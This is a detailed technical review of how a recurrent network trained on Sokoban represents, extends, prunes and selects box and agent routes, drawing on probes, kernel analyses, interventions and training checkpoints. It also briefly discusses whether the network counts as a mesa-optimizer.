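The top two scores confirm the last steps from plan to action, but they provide little evidence about planning. These channels feed almost directly into the choice of move, so we should expect editing them to change the move.

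The score for box channels is better evidence, because those channels are further from the output and hold moves that are still many steps away. That score is only slightly higher than the box probe's, and the margins of error overlap. The probe tests also used hard levels, while the channel paper uses medium levels by default. Single channels therefore control the boxes about as well as the probe does, but there isn't enough evidence to say they are better.

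For the agent, the improvement over the probe is larger than the margin of error. The score is still much lower than for boxes, and Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the agent channels affect the move only when the agent is not pushing a box. They did not exclude pushing moves, so the 53.2% includes many attempts that had little chance of working. A score for walking moves alone would be more informative. Adding the agent channels to the box channels raised success by less than two percentage points, again within the margin of error.

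These scores each concern a single move, so they do not show that an edited mark leads the network to build a whole new route, which Bush and colleagues did see in some of their handcrafted levels.

### What the labels leave out

Because people assigned the labels by eye, Taufeeque and colleagues also checked them numerically. For each square, they tried to predict each channel's activity as a weighted sum of 17 simple maps. Five maps show the current board, such as boxes and empty targets. The other twelve show future box moves, future agent moves and the next action, each in four directions. If the labels are right, these twelve maps should improve the predictions for path channels.

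| Group | Correlation using all 17 maps | Correlation using only the current board |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 66.4% | 20.8% |
| Agent movement, including next action | 50.8% | 13.3% |
| Combined path | 48.0% | 23.4% |
| Objects | 76.7% | 70.7% |
| No label | 40.3% | 15.5% |

The maps of the future raise the correlations a great deal, except for channels that mark objects already visible on the board. The paper's text says that the current board alone gives correlations below 20% for all channels, but its table contradicts this. Still, a correlation of 66.4% means the maps account for only about 44% of the variation in a typical box channel. Correlations for individual box channels range from 36% to 86%, and the lowest is below the average for unlabeled channels.

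Taufeeque and colleagues regard these correlations as lower bounds because their maps contain only zeros and ones, which cannot represent a mark that strengthens gradually or a route that the network evaluates and then rejects. This reading is reasonable, since a channel involved in planning should contain some routes that the network never takes. But the check can't distinguish rejected plans from activity unrelated to the label.

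The grouping of channels is also somewhat uncertain. The notes on the channels contain many question marks, and one unlabeled channel might, according to its note, show some of the boxes' moves to the left. Another channel is grouped with the combined path channels although it mostly marks targets. Moving a few such channels between groups would probably not overturn the results of the memory test, but it could change the exact percentages.

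The 21 unlabeled channels are the largest gap in this evidence. Taufeeque and colleagues describe them in one table as not very useful, but write in the main text that their activity is sometimes important and that the network seems to use them on harder levels. They call these channels "heuristics" and are confident that they affect the agent's move only through the short-term path channels, because several path channels predict the next move almost perfectly. This is weaker evidence than a direct test, since a path channel could predict the move very well even if another channel also influenced it.

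Some behaviour also remains unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on a second and then returns to the first, which saves walking. The path channels show where both boxes will go, but Taufeeque and colleagues don't know what determines when the agent switches between them. Moving the agent's starting position by one square can also change which route the network picks, even when the best solution stays the same. If simple rules from early in training survive in the finished network, they may well be in the parts that nobody has labelled yet.

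## Evidence from trained weights: how paths are extended, stopped and chosen

The probes and path channels show where a trained network keeps its plan, but not whether the plan spreads from square to square. To find out, Taufeeque and colleagues examined the kernels that connect the path channels. They found weights that carry activity from one square to the next, both in the direction a box will travel and in the opposite direction. They also altered some of these weights and some of the activity passing through them to check that the routes changed as expected.

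### From kernels to marks

Each gate in a layer adds up the contributions of several kernels. Leaving out pooling, the output gate is

o = tanh(E ∗ p + K₁ ∗ h(below) + K₂ ∗ h(previous) + b),

where ∗ stands for convolution, p is the encoded picture, h(below) is the output of the layer below, and h(previous) is the layer's own output at the previous tick. The gates i and j combine the same inputs through kernels of their own. The kernels E bring in the visible board, while K₁ and K₂ carry plans from square to square.

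The cell state matters much less than h, so Taufeeque and colleagues simplify the analysis by replacing what it carries over with a constant average, μ. This leaves

h ≈ o · tanh(μ + i · j).

The output gate can therefore reverse the sign of a mark. If the part in brackets is 1, its tanh is about 0.76, so an output gate of 0.8 gives a mark of 0.61 and an output gate of −0.8 gives −0.61. Negative marks spread to neighbouring squares through the same kernels as positive ones, and this clears away routes that fail.

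### How a route starts

The steps from the input image to a gate are all linear, so they combine into a single 9×9 kernel. Taufeeque and colleagues computed these kernels and displayed them in the game's colours, which shows what kinds of object switch a path channel on and from how far away.

The bottom-layer kernels start some path segments at boxes or the agent and end others at targets. In a channel that represents pushes down, for example, a box or the agent activates squares below it, a target activates squares above it, and both segments point down. The box-right kernel shown in the paper is an exception, since it starts segments only on the squares where a box or the agent stands.

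If a box and a target are only a few squares apart in a straight line, the encoder may mark most of the route between them in the first tick, before anything has had time to spread. On its own, this would be a local heuristic for pushing a box towards a nearby target in the same row or column. A network could use it without being able to extend routes further. Nobody can tell from the finished weights whether this network ever went through a stage of relying on the heuristic alone.

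### Extending a route in a straight line

The network extends these first segments with what Taufeeque and colleagues call *linear plan-extension kernels*, which connect channels that stand for the same direction. For example, a box that is due to move right from one square will arrive on the next square to the right and may well continue. In a box-right channel, a positive kernel weight on the left-hand neighbour therefore extends the route forward, by marking a square when the square to its left is already marked. A positive weight on the right-hand neighbour extends the route backward, because a box that will move right from a square may have come from the square to its left.

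In a simplified example, a box stands at the left end of a corridor (square 1) and its target is at the right end (T), so the box needs six pushes to the right. The first and last pushes already have marks, and each update extends a mark by one square.

```
Square       1  2  3  4  5  6  T
Start        →  .  .  .  .  →  .
Update 1     →  →  .  .  →  →  .
Update 2     →  →  →  →  →  →  .
```

With both kinds of extension, the two pieces meet after two updates. If both marks are present but only one piece grows, closing the gap takes four. If only the box's mark is present, forward extension would need five updates to reach square 6, and if only the target's mark is present, backward extension would need five to reach square 1. In general, extending from both ends closes a gap of n squares in n/2 updates, rounded up, while extending from one end takes n.

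In the real network, marks vary in strength instead of being on or off, the encoder may mark several squares at once, and successive layers can each add a square within a single tick. The example still shows why growing routes from both ends helps when the network has only nine layers of computation before it must move.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that separate kernels extend paths forward and backward, so researchers studying training can measure the two sets of weights independently at any checkpoint.

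The pattern is much clearer on average than in individual kernels. Taufeeque and colleagues show each kernel from one box-down channel to another, and say in the caption that most do not show the idealised pattern. A single kernel may contribute only part of an extension, with others contributing the rest, or it may also have another function. The averages are good evidence that the network as a whole extends routes in both directions, but weaker evidence that any given kernel is the forward or backward one, so anyone tracing these weights through training would do better to follow the averages.

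### Turning corners

*Turn plan-extension kernels* connect channels that stand for different directions. In the picture below, the middle square has a "right" mark, and the turn kernel adds two "up" marks.

```
.  .  .
.  →  ↑
.  ↑  .
```

The "up" mark on the right extends the route forward, with the box moving right and then going up from there. The "up" mark underneath extends it backward, with the box coming up from below and then moving right. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the same turn kernel makes both kinds of turn, but in this example the two depend on weights at different positions in the kernel, so it should be possible to measure them separately too.

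The turn kernels have smaller weights than the linear ones, so a route tends to go straight until something blocks it, and then turn. This suits the game, because changing the direction in which a box is pushed takes extra steps. After pushing a box to the right, the agent is to the left of the box and needs at least two steps to get below it before it can push the box up.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the extension kernels a *transition model*, the part of a search algorithm that records which state follows from which action. The kernels encode how a push changes a box's position, but this is only part of the rules. A push is possible only if the agent can walk to the square behind the box, and a 3×3 patch of the board doesn't show whether it can. The kernels can therefore extend a box's route into places where the agent could never push the box, as in the blocked corridor that Bush and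 colleagues decoded, so another mechanism has to remove such routes.

Something else also seems to guide the growth, because routes tend to head towards boxes and targets instead of spreading in every possible direction. This happens only when the box and target are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other, and Taufeeque and colleagues list it among the behaviours they can't explain.

### Stopping at obstacles

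The extension kernels alone would carry a route past its target or into a wall. Kernels that respond to walls, boxes and targets stop the route by making negative contributions to the path channels on the squares where it should end. These cancel the positive contributions from the extension kernels.

Taufeeque and colleagues show this for a box-right channel in the middle layer. It receives a finished route from a box-right channel in the bottom layer, and the forward and backward kernels both add activity that would lengthen the route. This extra activity falls on the target's square at one end and the box's square at the other. Negative contributions from the encoder and from channels that mark targets cancel it, so the route stays the right length.

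The network marks a square when the contributions in favour outweigh those against, with no separate step to check whether the move is legal. A route can therefore stop correctly in one place but pass through an obstacle in another if the balance is slightly off.

### Backing out of a dead end

When the network stops extending a route at a wall, the part it has already marked stays in place. If the route leads nowhere, the network also has to clear those marks, or they will keep competing with better routes. Taufeeque and colleagues followed an example of this on a 20×20 board.

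A route grew backward from the target until it reached a junction, where it could continue up the board or turn left. Because the route was growing backward, the upward part was made of "down" marks, and a leftward part would have been made of "right" marks. The linear kernels are stronger than the turn kernels, so the route went up. It turned at a wall and continued along a box-right channel until a second wall stopped it.

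At that wall, the channel's output gate was strongly negative, which put a negative mark on the square. Because the route had grown backward, retracing it meant moving in the direction the box would travel, so the forward kernels could carry the negative activity back along it. This weakened the "down" marks at the junction, which allowed the "right" marks there to take over, and a new piece of route grew to the left. The conference slides of Taufeeque and colleagues show the route at the wall at step 5 and the corrected route at step 9, so the correction took about four steps.

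To test this explanation, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the activity on the wall squares with its absolute value, which made every negative mark positive. The network no longer backed out of the failed route and instead continued it through the wall.

They repeated the intervention on moves from 512 levels. It had the expected effect in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, which hold distant moves, and in 48.9% for short-term ones. The channel in the 20×20 example is a long-term one. Negative activity from obstacles therefore seems to be the main reason that distant parts of a plan disappear, but it explains only about half of the cases in short-term channels. A likely reason is that short-term channels also suppress one another, so a route in one can fade because a competing route is stronger, even if it hasn't reached an obstacle.

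Given these results, planning from both ends is more useful than the corridor example suggests. Only forward kernels can carry negative activity back along a route that grew backward, and only backward kernels can do the same for a route that grew forward. A network with only one kind of kernel could still stop its routes at walls, but it couldn't clear them this way. This is a reason to expect the two kinds to develop close together in training, or at least to expect each to become more useful once the other exists.

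Taufeeque and colleagues also suggest that any other channel could influence the plan by adding activity to a route or subtracting it. Perhaps the network gives up a route this way when the agent can't reach the side of the box it needs to push from. But the example they traced begins at a visible wall, so this is a guess.

### Choosing one direction

When two routes leave the same square in different directions, the box can follow only one. A *winner-takes-all mechanism* among the network's short-term box channels, but not its long-term ones, selects the route. Each short-term channel strengthens itself and the others that represent the same direction, and weakens those that represent other directions on the same square.

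A small numerical example shows how this turns a slight lead into a clear choice. Suppose a square has a "down" mark of 0.6 and a "right" mark of 0.5. At each update, let each channel's new activity be 1.2 times its own old activity minus 0.6 times its rival's. (These weights are invented, and the example leaves out the gates.)

| Update | Down | Right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
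| 1 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.41 | −0.17 | 0.58 |

The difference grows by a factor of 1.8 each time. Both marks weaken at first, but "down" begins to recover once "right" is too weak to suppress it. In the real network, the gates increase the contrast further by pushing the weaker activity towards zero.

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were partly visible by tick 1 of step 0 (counting from zero), with similar activity on the box's own square. By the last tick of the following step, "down" dominated because the "down" channels reinforce themselves slightly more than the "right" channels do. When they set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, neither route could suppress the other, and both stayed active.

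This clean test shows that the suppression kernels can settle a tie, but it covers only one handmade level and one pair of directions. It doesn't measure how often the network depends on the kernels in ordinary levels, where one route usually has an advantage from the start.

The agent's own path can be less settled. In a level from Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 work, the agent had two equally good routes to a box. It took three steps to the right, returned to where it had started, and then went left. When the researchers used a probe to edit the plan on the first step only, the agent followed the route they had chosen without turning back, as one would expect if the two routes compete in the plan. Without the edit, neither route had evidently won firmly before the agent set off.

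### How far a route can reach

Routes do not grow to any length even when the network has more time, although the kernels apply everywhere. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues made a series of zig-zag levels in which the agent has to push boxes through vertical lanes. The levels are long but involve no difficult choices. The network solved every size up to 15×15 and none from 16×16 upwards, however many thinking steps it had.

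The weights offer an explanation. Taufeeque and colleagues later found that marks fade as they travel, and that the original network can't extend a plan beyond about 10 to 15 squares. Suppose each extension passes on 80% of a mark's strength. After 12 squares, only 0.8¹², or about 7%, is left. If the kernels were 1.2 times as strong, each extension would pass on 96%, and 61% would remain after 12 squares. (The 80% is an assumption, chosen only to show how much a small change can matter.)

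Taufeeque and colleagues tried this on the real network by multiplying the kernels that read the hidden state by 1.2. The altered network solved the zig-zag levels up to 25×25. A similar change let it solve a 40×40 version of the level with the dead end, where the original network's plan had faded before the pieces could connect. The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40×40 level as 1.4, but according to an appendix, the network solved the level with 1.2 and got stuck in a loop with 1.4. The appendix seems more plausible, since in the simple model above a factor of 1.4 would make marks grow stronger with every square they travelled.

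The altered network succeeds without further training, which is good evidence that the extension mechanism is real and that weak marks held the original network back. It is less specific than the evidence from removing the suppression kernels. The kernels that read the hidden state also handle turns, suppression and the step from plan to action, so strengthening them all together can't show which one made the difference.

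The limit makes sense given the training boards, which had 8×8 playable squares. Few routes on these boards need to run for 15 squares without reaching a box or target, so training would have put little pressure on the network to carry marks any further.

### The same parts in four more networks

A mechanism found in one network might be an accident of its random starting weights, so Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more DRC(3,3) networks they had trained from different random seeds. They automated the labelling because inspecting every channel by hand again would have taken a long time. For each channel, a program tried different shifts and signs, measured how well the channel predicted box and agent moves, and assigned a label if the AUC was above 0.95.

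| Network | Box channels | Agent channels | Short-term | Long-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 | 7 | 33 | 5 |
| Seed 2 | 21 | 7 | 26 | 2 |
| Seed 3 | 28 | 8 | 31 | 5 |
| Seed 4 | 27 | 8 | 30 | 5 |
| Seed 5 | 27 | 6 | 28 | 5 |

All five networks have channels for both near and distant moves. Each network also has three or four of each kind of channel that represents the next action. These counts are approximate. The table lists 31 box channels for the original network, but the researchers found only 20 by hand, perhaps because the automatic method includes some that they had classed as mixtures of directions. Measured against the hand labels, the automatic method identifies box and agent channels with an F1 score of 73.7%.

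The averaged kernels match better across networks than the channel counts do. Every network has kernels that extend routes forward and others that extend them backward. The suppression between directions is slightly less certain, because the paper's text reports it in most networks and a caption reports it in all of them. The comparison covers the channels and weights but not the causal tests, so it shows that the other networks have the same parts, but not that each part plays the same role.

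All five also share a design, a game and a training method, and Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that a different kind of network might learn a different algorithm. Still, this replication makes it much more reasonable to study how the mechanism forms, because if each random seed had produced its own way of planning, the history of a single training run would tell us little about other runs.

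### Is this search?

These kernels are relevant to whether the network searches. Taufeeque and colleagues doubted that it does in 2024, after failing to find a stored value for each plan. They had looked for these values by training probes to predict the network's own estimate of future reward. Probes that read a whole layer explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in that estimate. Probes that read one square at a time explained 41.0% to 79.2%, and the pictures they produced showed no sign of separate values for separate plans.

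A much simpler probe points to the likely reason for the first result. It received only each channel's average over the board, yet still explained between 95.2% and 99.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues think the successful probes were in effect measuring how many squares the agent would step on, since a longer plan means more penalties before the final reward. That count is a single value for the whole position, so it can't be used to compare two routes.

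In the later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the strength of the marks along a route acts as a different kind of value, a score for the route. Evidence for the route strengthens its marks, and obstacles weaken them. The extension kernels spread both effects along the route, and when two routes compete, the stronger one survives. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the 2024 probes tested for predicted reward, not mark strength.

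To test whether this score reflects a route's length, Taufeeque and colleagues set up a level with two routes to a target, one 7 squares long and the other 13. Ordinarily the shorter route connects first and then suppresses the others. When they removed this head start by beginning with both routes already drawn to within two squares of the target, the network chose the 13-square route.

If the marks had reflected the penalty of 0.1 points per step, the six extra pushes would have put the longer route at least 0.6 points behind. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the score doesn't capture length at all, and that the network usually finds short routes only because they connect sooner. One level is weak evidence for "at all", since a slight preference for short routes could be outweighed by something stronger, such as the preference for certain directions. But the test shows that the network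 can choose a much longer route when the shorter one doesn't connect sooner.

The score therefore distinguishes routes that connect from routes that fail, but apparently does not rank the routes that connect. The 2024 definition of search requires several plans, and the network meets this requirement at least in part. In the level with the tie, both routes exist side by side, and the informal channel notes describe one channel as showing all possible paths to the targets and another as seeming to contain alternatives. The definition also requires an estimate of how each plan would turn out, and whether the network makes one is less clear. Hitting a wall is a kind of predicted outcome, and the network rejects routes because of it. This strengthens the weakest part of Bush and colleagues' case for planning, but a conventional search would also compare how good the successful routes are.

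The network also scores routes for individual boxes rather than arrangements of the whole board. In one level from the 2024 work of Taufeeque and colleagues, two boxes on the right both have routes to the same target. The agent pushes one box onto the target, then removes it to make room for the other, and repeats this indefinitely. Each route makes sense on its own, but a solution can't include both. A search over complete positions would detect that it was returning to one it had already visited. Such failures are rare, so the network usually resolves these conflicts, but the mechanisms described so far don't fully explain how.

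On balance, the network searches in the loose sense that it extends several partial routes, abandons those that fail and selects among the rest. It doesn't compare the expected results of complete plans, as a stricter definition of search would require, and the later work gives no reason to reverse that part of the 2024 conclusion.

### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues already described the Sokoban network as a *mesa-optimizer* in their 2024 post, when their evidence was mostly that it plays better with extra time. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019 for a learned system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. Such systems interest AI safety researchers because the learned goal might differ from the one that training was meant to instil.

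A reader of the post objected that the definition requires a system to search internally through a space of possibilities. Extra time might instead help the network extract more complicated features from the picture, as a deeper network without recurrence could.

We can partly answer this objection from the weights, which show that the network uses the extra time to extend particular routes, back out of dead ends and choose between directions. This is a much more specific description than "extracting features". But the two descriptions are not sharply distinct, because a deep enough network without recurrence could carry out the same steps from layer to layer. The routes decoded from the ResNet of Bush and colleagues are tentative evidence that this one does.

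Taufeeque and colleagues consider it settled that the network is a mesa-optimizer. They cite its planning process and the score carried by the marks. They also argue that its learned goal differs from the training reward because it ignores the penalty for each step, a difference they consider harmless. Their wording has varied somewhat. The title of an earlier version included the term "value function", which the final title omits, and their conference slides use both "sort of a value function" and "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer".

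*A Recurrent CNN Finds Maze Paths by Filling Dead Ends*, an earlier post from the same organisation, FAR AI, shows that even a small network that solves loop-free mazes can count as a learned optimizer. The network spreads negative values inward from the dead ends, and a junction becomes negative if all the branches leading into it are negative. Only the path between the two chosen points remains. The post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but says its range of goals is too narrow to teach us much about more capable systems.

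The Sokoban network is more impressive than the maze network because it handles several boxes, chooses between routes and stores moves for later. But it clears dead ends in a similar way, and its range of goals is also narrow. It connects boxes to targets, and nobody has shown that it could do anything else. Calling it a mesa-optimizer is defensible if spreading marks over a board counts as searching through possible routes. Even then, the mismatch between its behavior and the training reward is weak evidence that it has a separate goal. Shorter routes nearly always connected first during training, so the network could learn to prefer them without any part that measures length. That may be why it ignores length when two routes connect at the same time.

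## Evidence from weights at training checkpoints

The finished weights show how the parts of the planner work together, but finding out which part came first requires comparing copies of the weights saved during training. Taufeeque and colleagues did this for one part, the suppression between rival directions, in a short appendix to their path-channel paper. They found that its characteristic pattern appears by 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training. Their measurements don't establish their further claim that extension kernels and suppression kernels emerge in "distinct phases".

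### Two averages and an index

Taufeeque and colleagues identified the short-term box channels in the finished network, then examined the kernels between them at every available checkpoint. They labeled 13 channels as this type by hand: two for up, three for down, four for left and four for right. They divided the kernels into two groups and averaged the weights in each.

The *self-connection* is the average weight in kernels that link a direction to itself, such as box-down to box-down. Marks for the same direction strengthen each other if this average is positive. The *cross-connection* is the average weight in kernels that link different directions, such as box-down to box-right, and rival directions weaken each other if it is negative. The appendix defines both as average weight "magnitudes", but the researchers must have kept the signs, because a magnitude can't be negative.

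They then combined the two averages into an index that runs from −1 to +1:

index = (self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

An index of +1 means that the self-connection is positive and the cross-connection negative, as a winner-takes-all mechanism requires. Training went through four phases:

| Environment steps | The two averages | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 million | Both near zero | About −1 |
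| 10 to 19 million | Self becomes positive, cross becomes negative | Rises sharply |
| 19 million | Both have the signs they keep | +1 |
| 19 to 2,000 million | Self grows to about 0.5, cross to about −0.2 | +1 |

Training updates the network's weights once every 5,120 steps, so it had made about 3,700 of its 391,200 updates by step 19 million. The updates had shrunk by only about 1% by then, so the training schedule can't explain why the change came when it did.

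The network may already have been fairly good at easy levels when the suppression pattern appeared, even though this was less than 1% of the way through training. Episodes last at most 120 steps, so the network had attempted at least 158,000 levels by then. The similar network that Guez and colleagues trained could solve 80% of unfiltered test levels after 20 million steps.

### Why the index jumps

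The jump from −1 to +1 looks dramatic, but much of the drama comes from the formula. If self is positive and cross is negative, then self − cross equals |self| + |cross|, and the index is exactly +1 however small the two numbers are. If the signs are the other way round, it is exactly −1. Only when both averages have the same sign can the index fall anywhere in between. Here are some examples, in which only the last row comes from the real network:

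| Self | Cross | Calculation | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.002 | 0.002 | −0.004 / 0.004 | −1 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | −0.001 / 0.003 | −0.33 |
| 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.002 / 0.006 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | −0.004 | 0.014 / 0.014 | +1 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.7 / 0.7 | +1 |

Between the first and fourth rows, the index covers its whole range while the self-connection changes by only 0.012. Between the fourth and fifth rows, both averages grow fifty-fold but the index stays the same. The sharp transition at 19 million steps therefore reflects a change in sign rather than strength.

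The index of −1 at the start probably means very little. Training begins with random weights, whose standard deviation in this network is at most about 0.06. If the two averages cover the same kernels as the paper's picture of the finished mechanism, which includes all four gates and inputs from both the layer itself and the layer below, there are 128 kernels in the first group and 328 in the second. If each kernel contributes one weight, chance alone would typically leave the first average within about 0.005 of zero and the second within about 0.003. Either could have either sign, so one random network in four would start at exactly −1. The index could also stay there for millions of steps simply because averages that barely move usually keep their signs. Taufeeque and colleagues interpret the −1 as a lack of suppression or, "if anything", its opposite, and the first interpretation is safer.

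The averages stay near zero for the first 10 million steps, but this doesn't show that the individual weights were small, or that the network hadn't learned anything useful with them. If half of the weights in a group were 0.3 and the other half −0.3, their average would also be zero.

Strength matters because weak suppression can't settle a contest. In the invented example from the previous section, the leader's advantage grew by a factor of 1.8 at each update. If both weights were a tenth as large, the index would still be +1, but the advantage would shrink to 18% of its size at each update and both marks would fade. The real network has many kernels and several gates acting at once, so we can't calculate from the averages how strong the weights need to be. The appendix plots both averages but doesn't give their values at 19 million steps.

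A direct test would be to repeat at successive checkpoints the experiment on two equally good routes. If removing the suppression kernels made no difference at 19 million training steps, the suppression would have the right signs by then but still be too weak to determine the route. The planner seems to have been still developing at this stage, since Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that most of the benefit from thinking steps appeared over the first 70 million training steps.

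Even if the suppression worked by 19 million steps, the network might have learned local heuristics first and not yet been building routes. A network that only pushes boxes towards neighbouring targets must still choose a direction when a box has targets on two sides. Suppression between "right" and "down" would help it choose, even if its marks never extended beyond a single square.

### Did extension and suppression emerge separately?

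The phases in the appendix all describe one mechanism. Taufeeque and colleagues report no separate measurements for forward extension, backward extension or turns, so they can't compare when these develop with when suppression does. Perhaps they meant only that the planner as a whole develops in stages, first slowly and then quickly. If they meant that extension and suppression appear at different times, they would need at least one more curve to show it.

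The self-connection can't serve as that curve, because it may mix several functions. The kernels that link a direction to itself are also the ones that extend routes in a straight line. Here are three simplified kernels from one box-right channel to another, ignoring any shift between the channels and the board:

```
Holds a mark      Extends forward   Extends backward
0    0    0       0    0    0       0    0    0
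0    0.5  0       0.5  0    0       0    0    0.5
0    0    0       0    0    0       0    0    0
```

Averaging all nine weights would give the three kernels the same value, about 0.056, so a rise in the self-connection could come from any of them. Turns cause a similar problem for the cross-connection, since a kernel between two directions can have a negative central weight for suppression and positive weights around it for turning corners.

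The appendix doesn't specify whether the averages cover whole kernels or only the weights that act on the same square. If they cover whole kernels, the self-connection average includes extension. Because the two averages change over the same 9 million steps, this would be weak evidence that extension and suppression developed together rather than in distinct phases. If they cover only the same-square weights, they contain no information about extension.

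Averaging can also hide strong connections. Some channels use negative marks, and a useful kernel from one of these may need positive weights for some gates and negative weights for others. In the finished network, the kernel that copies from a box-down channel to an agent-down channel has positive weights for the gates i and o and negative weights for j and f. This kernel isn't in either average, but its box-down channel is one of the 13. If a kernel between two box channels had weights of 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 for the four gates, it would add nothing to the average despite having a large effect. Taufeeque and colleagues don't mention a correction for this in the appendix.

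Another problem is that the channels were chosen by their role at the end of training. A channel that represents "box down" after 2 billion steps may have represented something else after 5 million, when a different channel may have represented "down". The 19-million-step figure therefore marks when the channels of the finished planner acquire the right signs. An earlier form of suppression in other channels would not show up.

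The speed of the transition is uncertain too. The appendix does not list the checkpoints, and if there were few between 10 and 19 million steps, a fairly gradual change could look sudden. The analysis also appears to follow only the main network. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar kernels in four other networks, but they examined those at the end of training, so we don't know whether suppression appeared at a similar time in each.

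Taufeeque and colleagues also presented this work in an abstract in the 2026 conference proceedings and in slides. The abstract describes how the network plans but not how it learned to, and the slides contain no measurements of weights at checkpoints.

### How to time forward and backward extension

The finished network provides most of what researchers would need to determine separately when forward and backward plan extension develop during training. Nobody has yet tried the procedure proposed below.

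The analysis should track three weights across checkpoints in each kernel that links a direction to itself. The weight on the previous square of the route drives forward extension, the weight on the next square drives backward extension, and the weight on the same square lets a mark sustain itself. It should include long-term channels as well as short-term ones, because the long-term channels hold the distant parts of routes.

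The difficulty is finding the right weights, because many channels are shifted relative to the board. Let d be a channel's shift, written as (row, column) with rows counted downwards, and let u be the position of the square to be read, relative to the square being marked. The relevant weight is then at position

a = u + d(sending channel) − d(receiving channel),

where (0, 0) is the centre of the kernel. If either part of a is larger than 1 or smaller than −1, the kernel can't make that connection in one step.

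For example, the kernel from channel 15 in the top layer to channel 9 in the bottom layer connects two channels that stand for box-right. Channel 15 stores its marks one square up and one to the left, so its shift is (−1, −1), and channel 9 has no shift.

| Connection | u | a | Where the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward extension | (0, −1) | (−1, −2) | Outside the kernel |
| Backward extension | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | Directly above the centre |

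This kernel can extend a route backward but not forward. Because of the shifts, the weight to the left of the centre reads the square *below* the one being marked. Someone who ignored the shifts would mistake it for the forward weight. Averaging such weights over many kernels would mix the two directions.

The shifts need checking first. Taufeeque and colleagues calculated a shift for every channel and report that all are accurate, but some disagree with the informal notes in the same paper. For example, the calculated shift of channel 13 in the middle layer, another box-right channel, is one square up, while the notes put it one square to the left. Shifts, signs and labels may also change during training, so it would be sensible to follow the final network's channels back through the checkpoints and, separately, to relabel the channels at each one with the automatic method that Taufeeque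 and colleagues used on their four other networks. If the two approaches gave different timings, the functions probably moved between channels.

Signs are harder to correct than shifts because the gates multiply one another, so reversing the sign of every weight doesn't always give the right answer for a channel with negative marks. Researchers could instead add a small test mark to the sending channel while the network plays and record how much the receiving channel changes on the next and previous squares of the route. If they counted a change as positive when it strengthened the intended mark, they could measure forward and backward extension in the same units whatever the signs of the channels.

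The comparison should use strength as well as sign, to avoid the problem with the suppression index. One option is to find when each kind of extension first reaches half its final strength, and to compare both with a control group of randomly chosen channel pairs. Half is an arbitrary threshold, so it would be worth checking whether the order stays the same at a quarter and three quarters.

### Testing each direction on special boards

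Weights of the right size might still fail to produce a route, so each checkpoint should also be run on test boards. A board with boxes but no targets isolates forward extension, and one with targets but no boxes isolates backward extension. Both boards should omit the agent, as some of Bush and colleagues' test levels did, because routes can start from the agent as well as from boxes and targets.

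The test should measure how far the marks spread from tick to tick. The encoder alone can mark squares up to four away from a box or target, so in a straight corridor of eight squares with a box at one end, marks five or more squares from the box would be better evidence of spreading than shorter ones. Setting the forward weights to zero should then stop the growth from boxes while leaving the growth from targets mostly intact, and removing the backward weights should do the reverse.

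The test might fail even on the finished network, which never trained on boards without boxes or targets. Its routes tend to head towards these objects, so a box with no target might not start a long route. Researchers should therefore try the boards on the final checkpoint first. If routes don't grow there, researchers can't infer anything about the order of learning from their absence at an early checkpoint. In a milder version, researchers would keep both objects but place them far apart, and measure the growth from each end before the pieces meet.

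If forward extension became strong at 12 million steps and backward extension at 40 million, and results on the special boards matched, that would be good evidence of separate stages. If both became strong between the same two checkpoints, they might have formed together or in quick succession. The result would also need repeating in other networks. If the order were random, five networks would still all show the same order one time in 16.

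### Are the checkpoints public?

At least some of the training checkpoints are public. FAR AI's repository of the Sokoban networks, *learned-planner* (2024), includes an upload dated 15 July 2024 and labelled "Upload all the checkpoints". It has folders for five DRC(3,3) training runs, whose identifiers match the five networks that Taufeeque and colleagues later compared. According to the model description in *Trained learned planners* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024), the checkpoints are named by step count, and the main network's last one is at 2,002,944,000 steps. The accompanying code, AlignmentResearch's *Learned Planner*, can load a checkpoint into PyTorch, a standard neural network library, where researchers can read and edit its weights.

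The description doesn't give the spacing between checkpoints, which matters most here. Determining when forward and backward extension develop would require several checkpoints from the first 20 million steps, ideally about one every million. The main run presumably has some from this period, because Taufeeque and colleagues date the change in suppression to between 10 and 19 million steps.

If there are too few checkpoints, researchers could train new networks with the published training code and save copies more often. They might not have to finish the run, since 100 million steps is only 5% of it. But if they stopped early, they would have to label the channels of a network that was still learning, without knowing which channels would keep their roles to the end of training.

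## Evidence from probes at training checkpoints

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of its 250-million-step training run. They used these checkpoints to test whether the network's plans appear at the same time as its ability to benefit from extra thinking, and found that the two grow together early in training. This supports the view that the network uses its plans, but provides little evidence about which part of the planner came first. The checkpoints are close enough together to reveal whether one part formed well before another, but Bush and colleagues didn't use them for that purpose.

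### Four results from fifty checkpoints

For each checkpoint, Bush and colleagues trained new 1×1 probes to read the network's two maps of the future, one of box pushes and one of the agent's steps. The checkpoint played 1,000 levels for training data and 500 for test data. It also attempted 1,000 medium levels with and without five thinking steps at the start, and the researchers counted how many it solved only with those steps.

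The probes could decode both maps early in training. Their scores at 50 million steps were still somewhat below those for the finished network, so the maps improved a little after that. The checkpoint probes were trained on only a third as many episodes, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, because even 1,000 short episodes contain about 2 million labelled squares, which is plenty for such a small probe.

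The network also learned early to improve its maps while it waited. Bush and colleagues measured this improvement by subtracting the maps' macro F1 at the first of the 15 ticks in five thinking steps from their macro F1 at the last.

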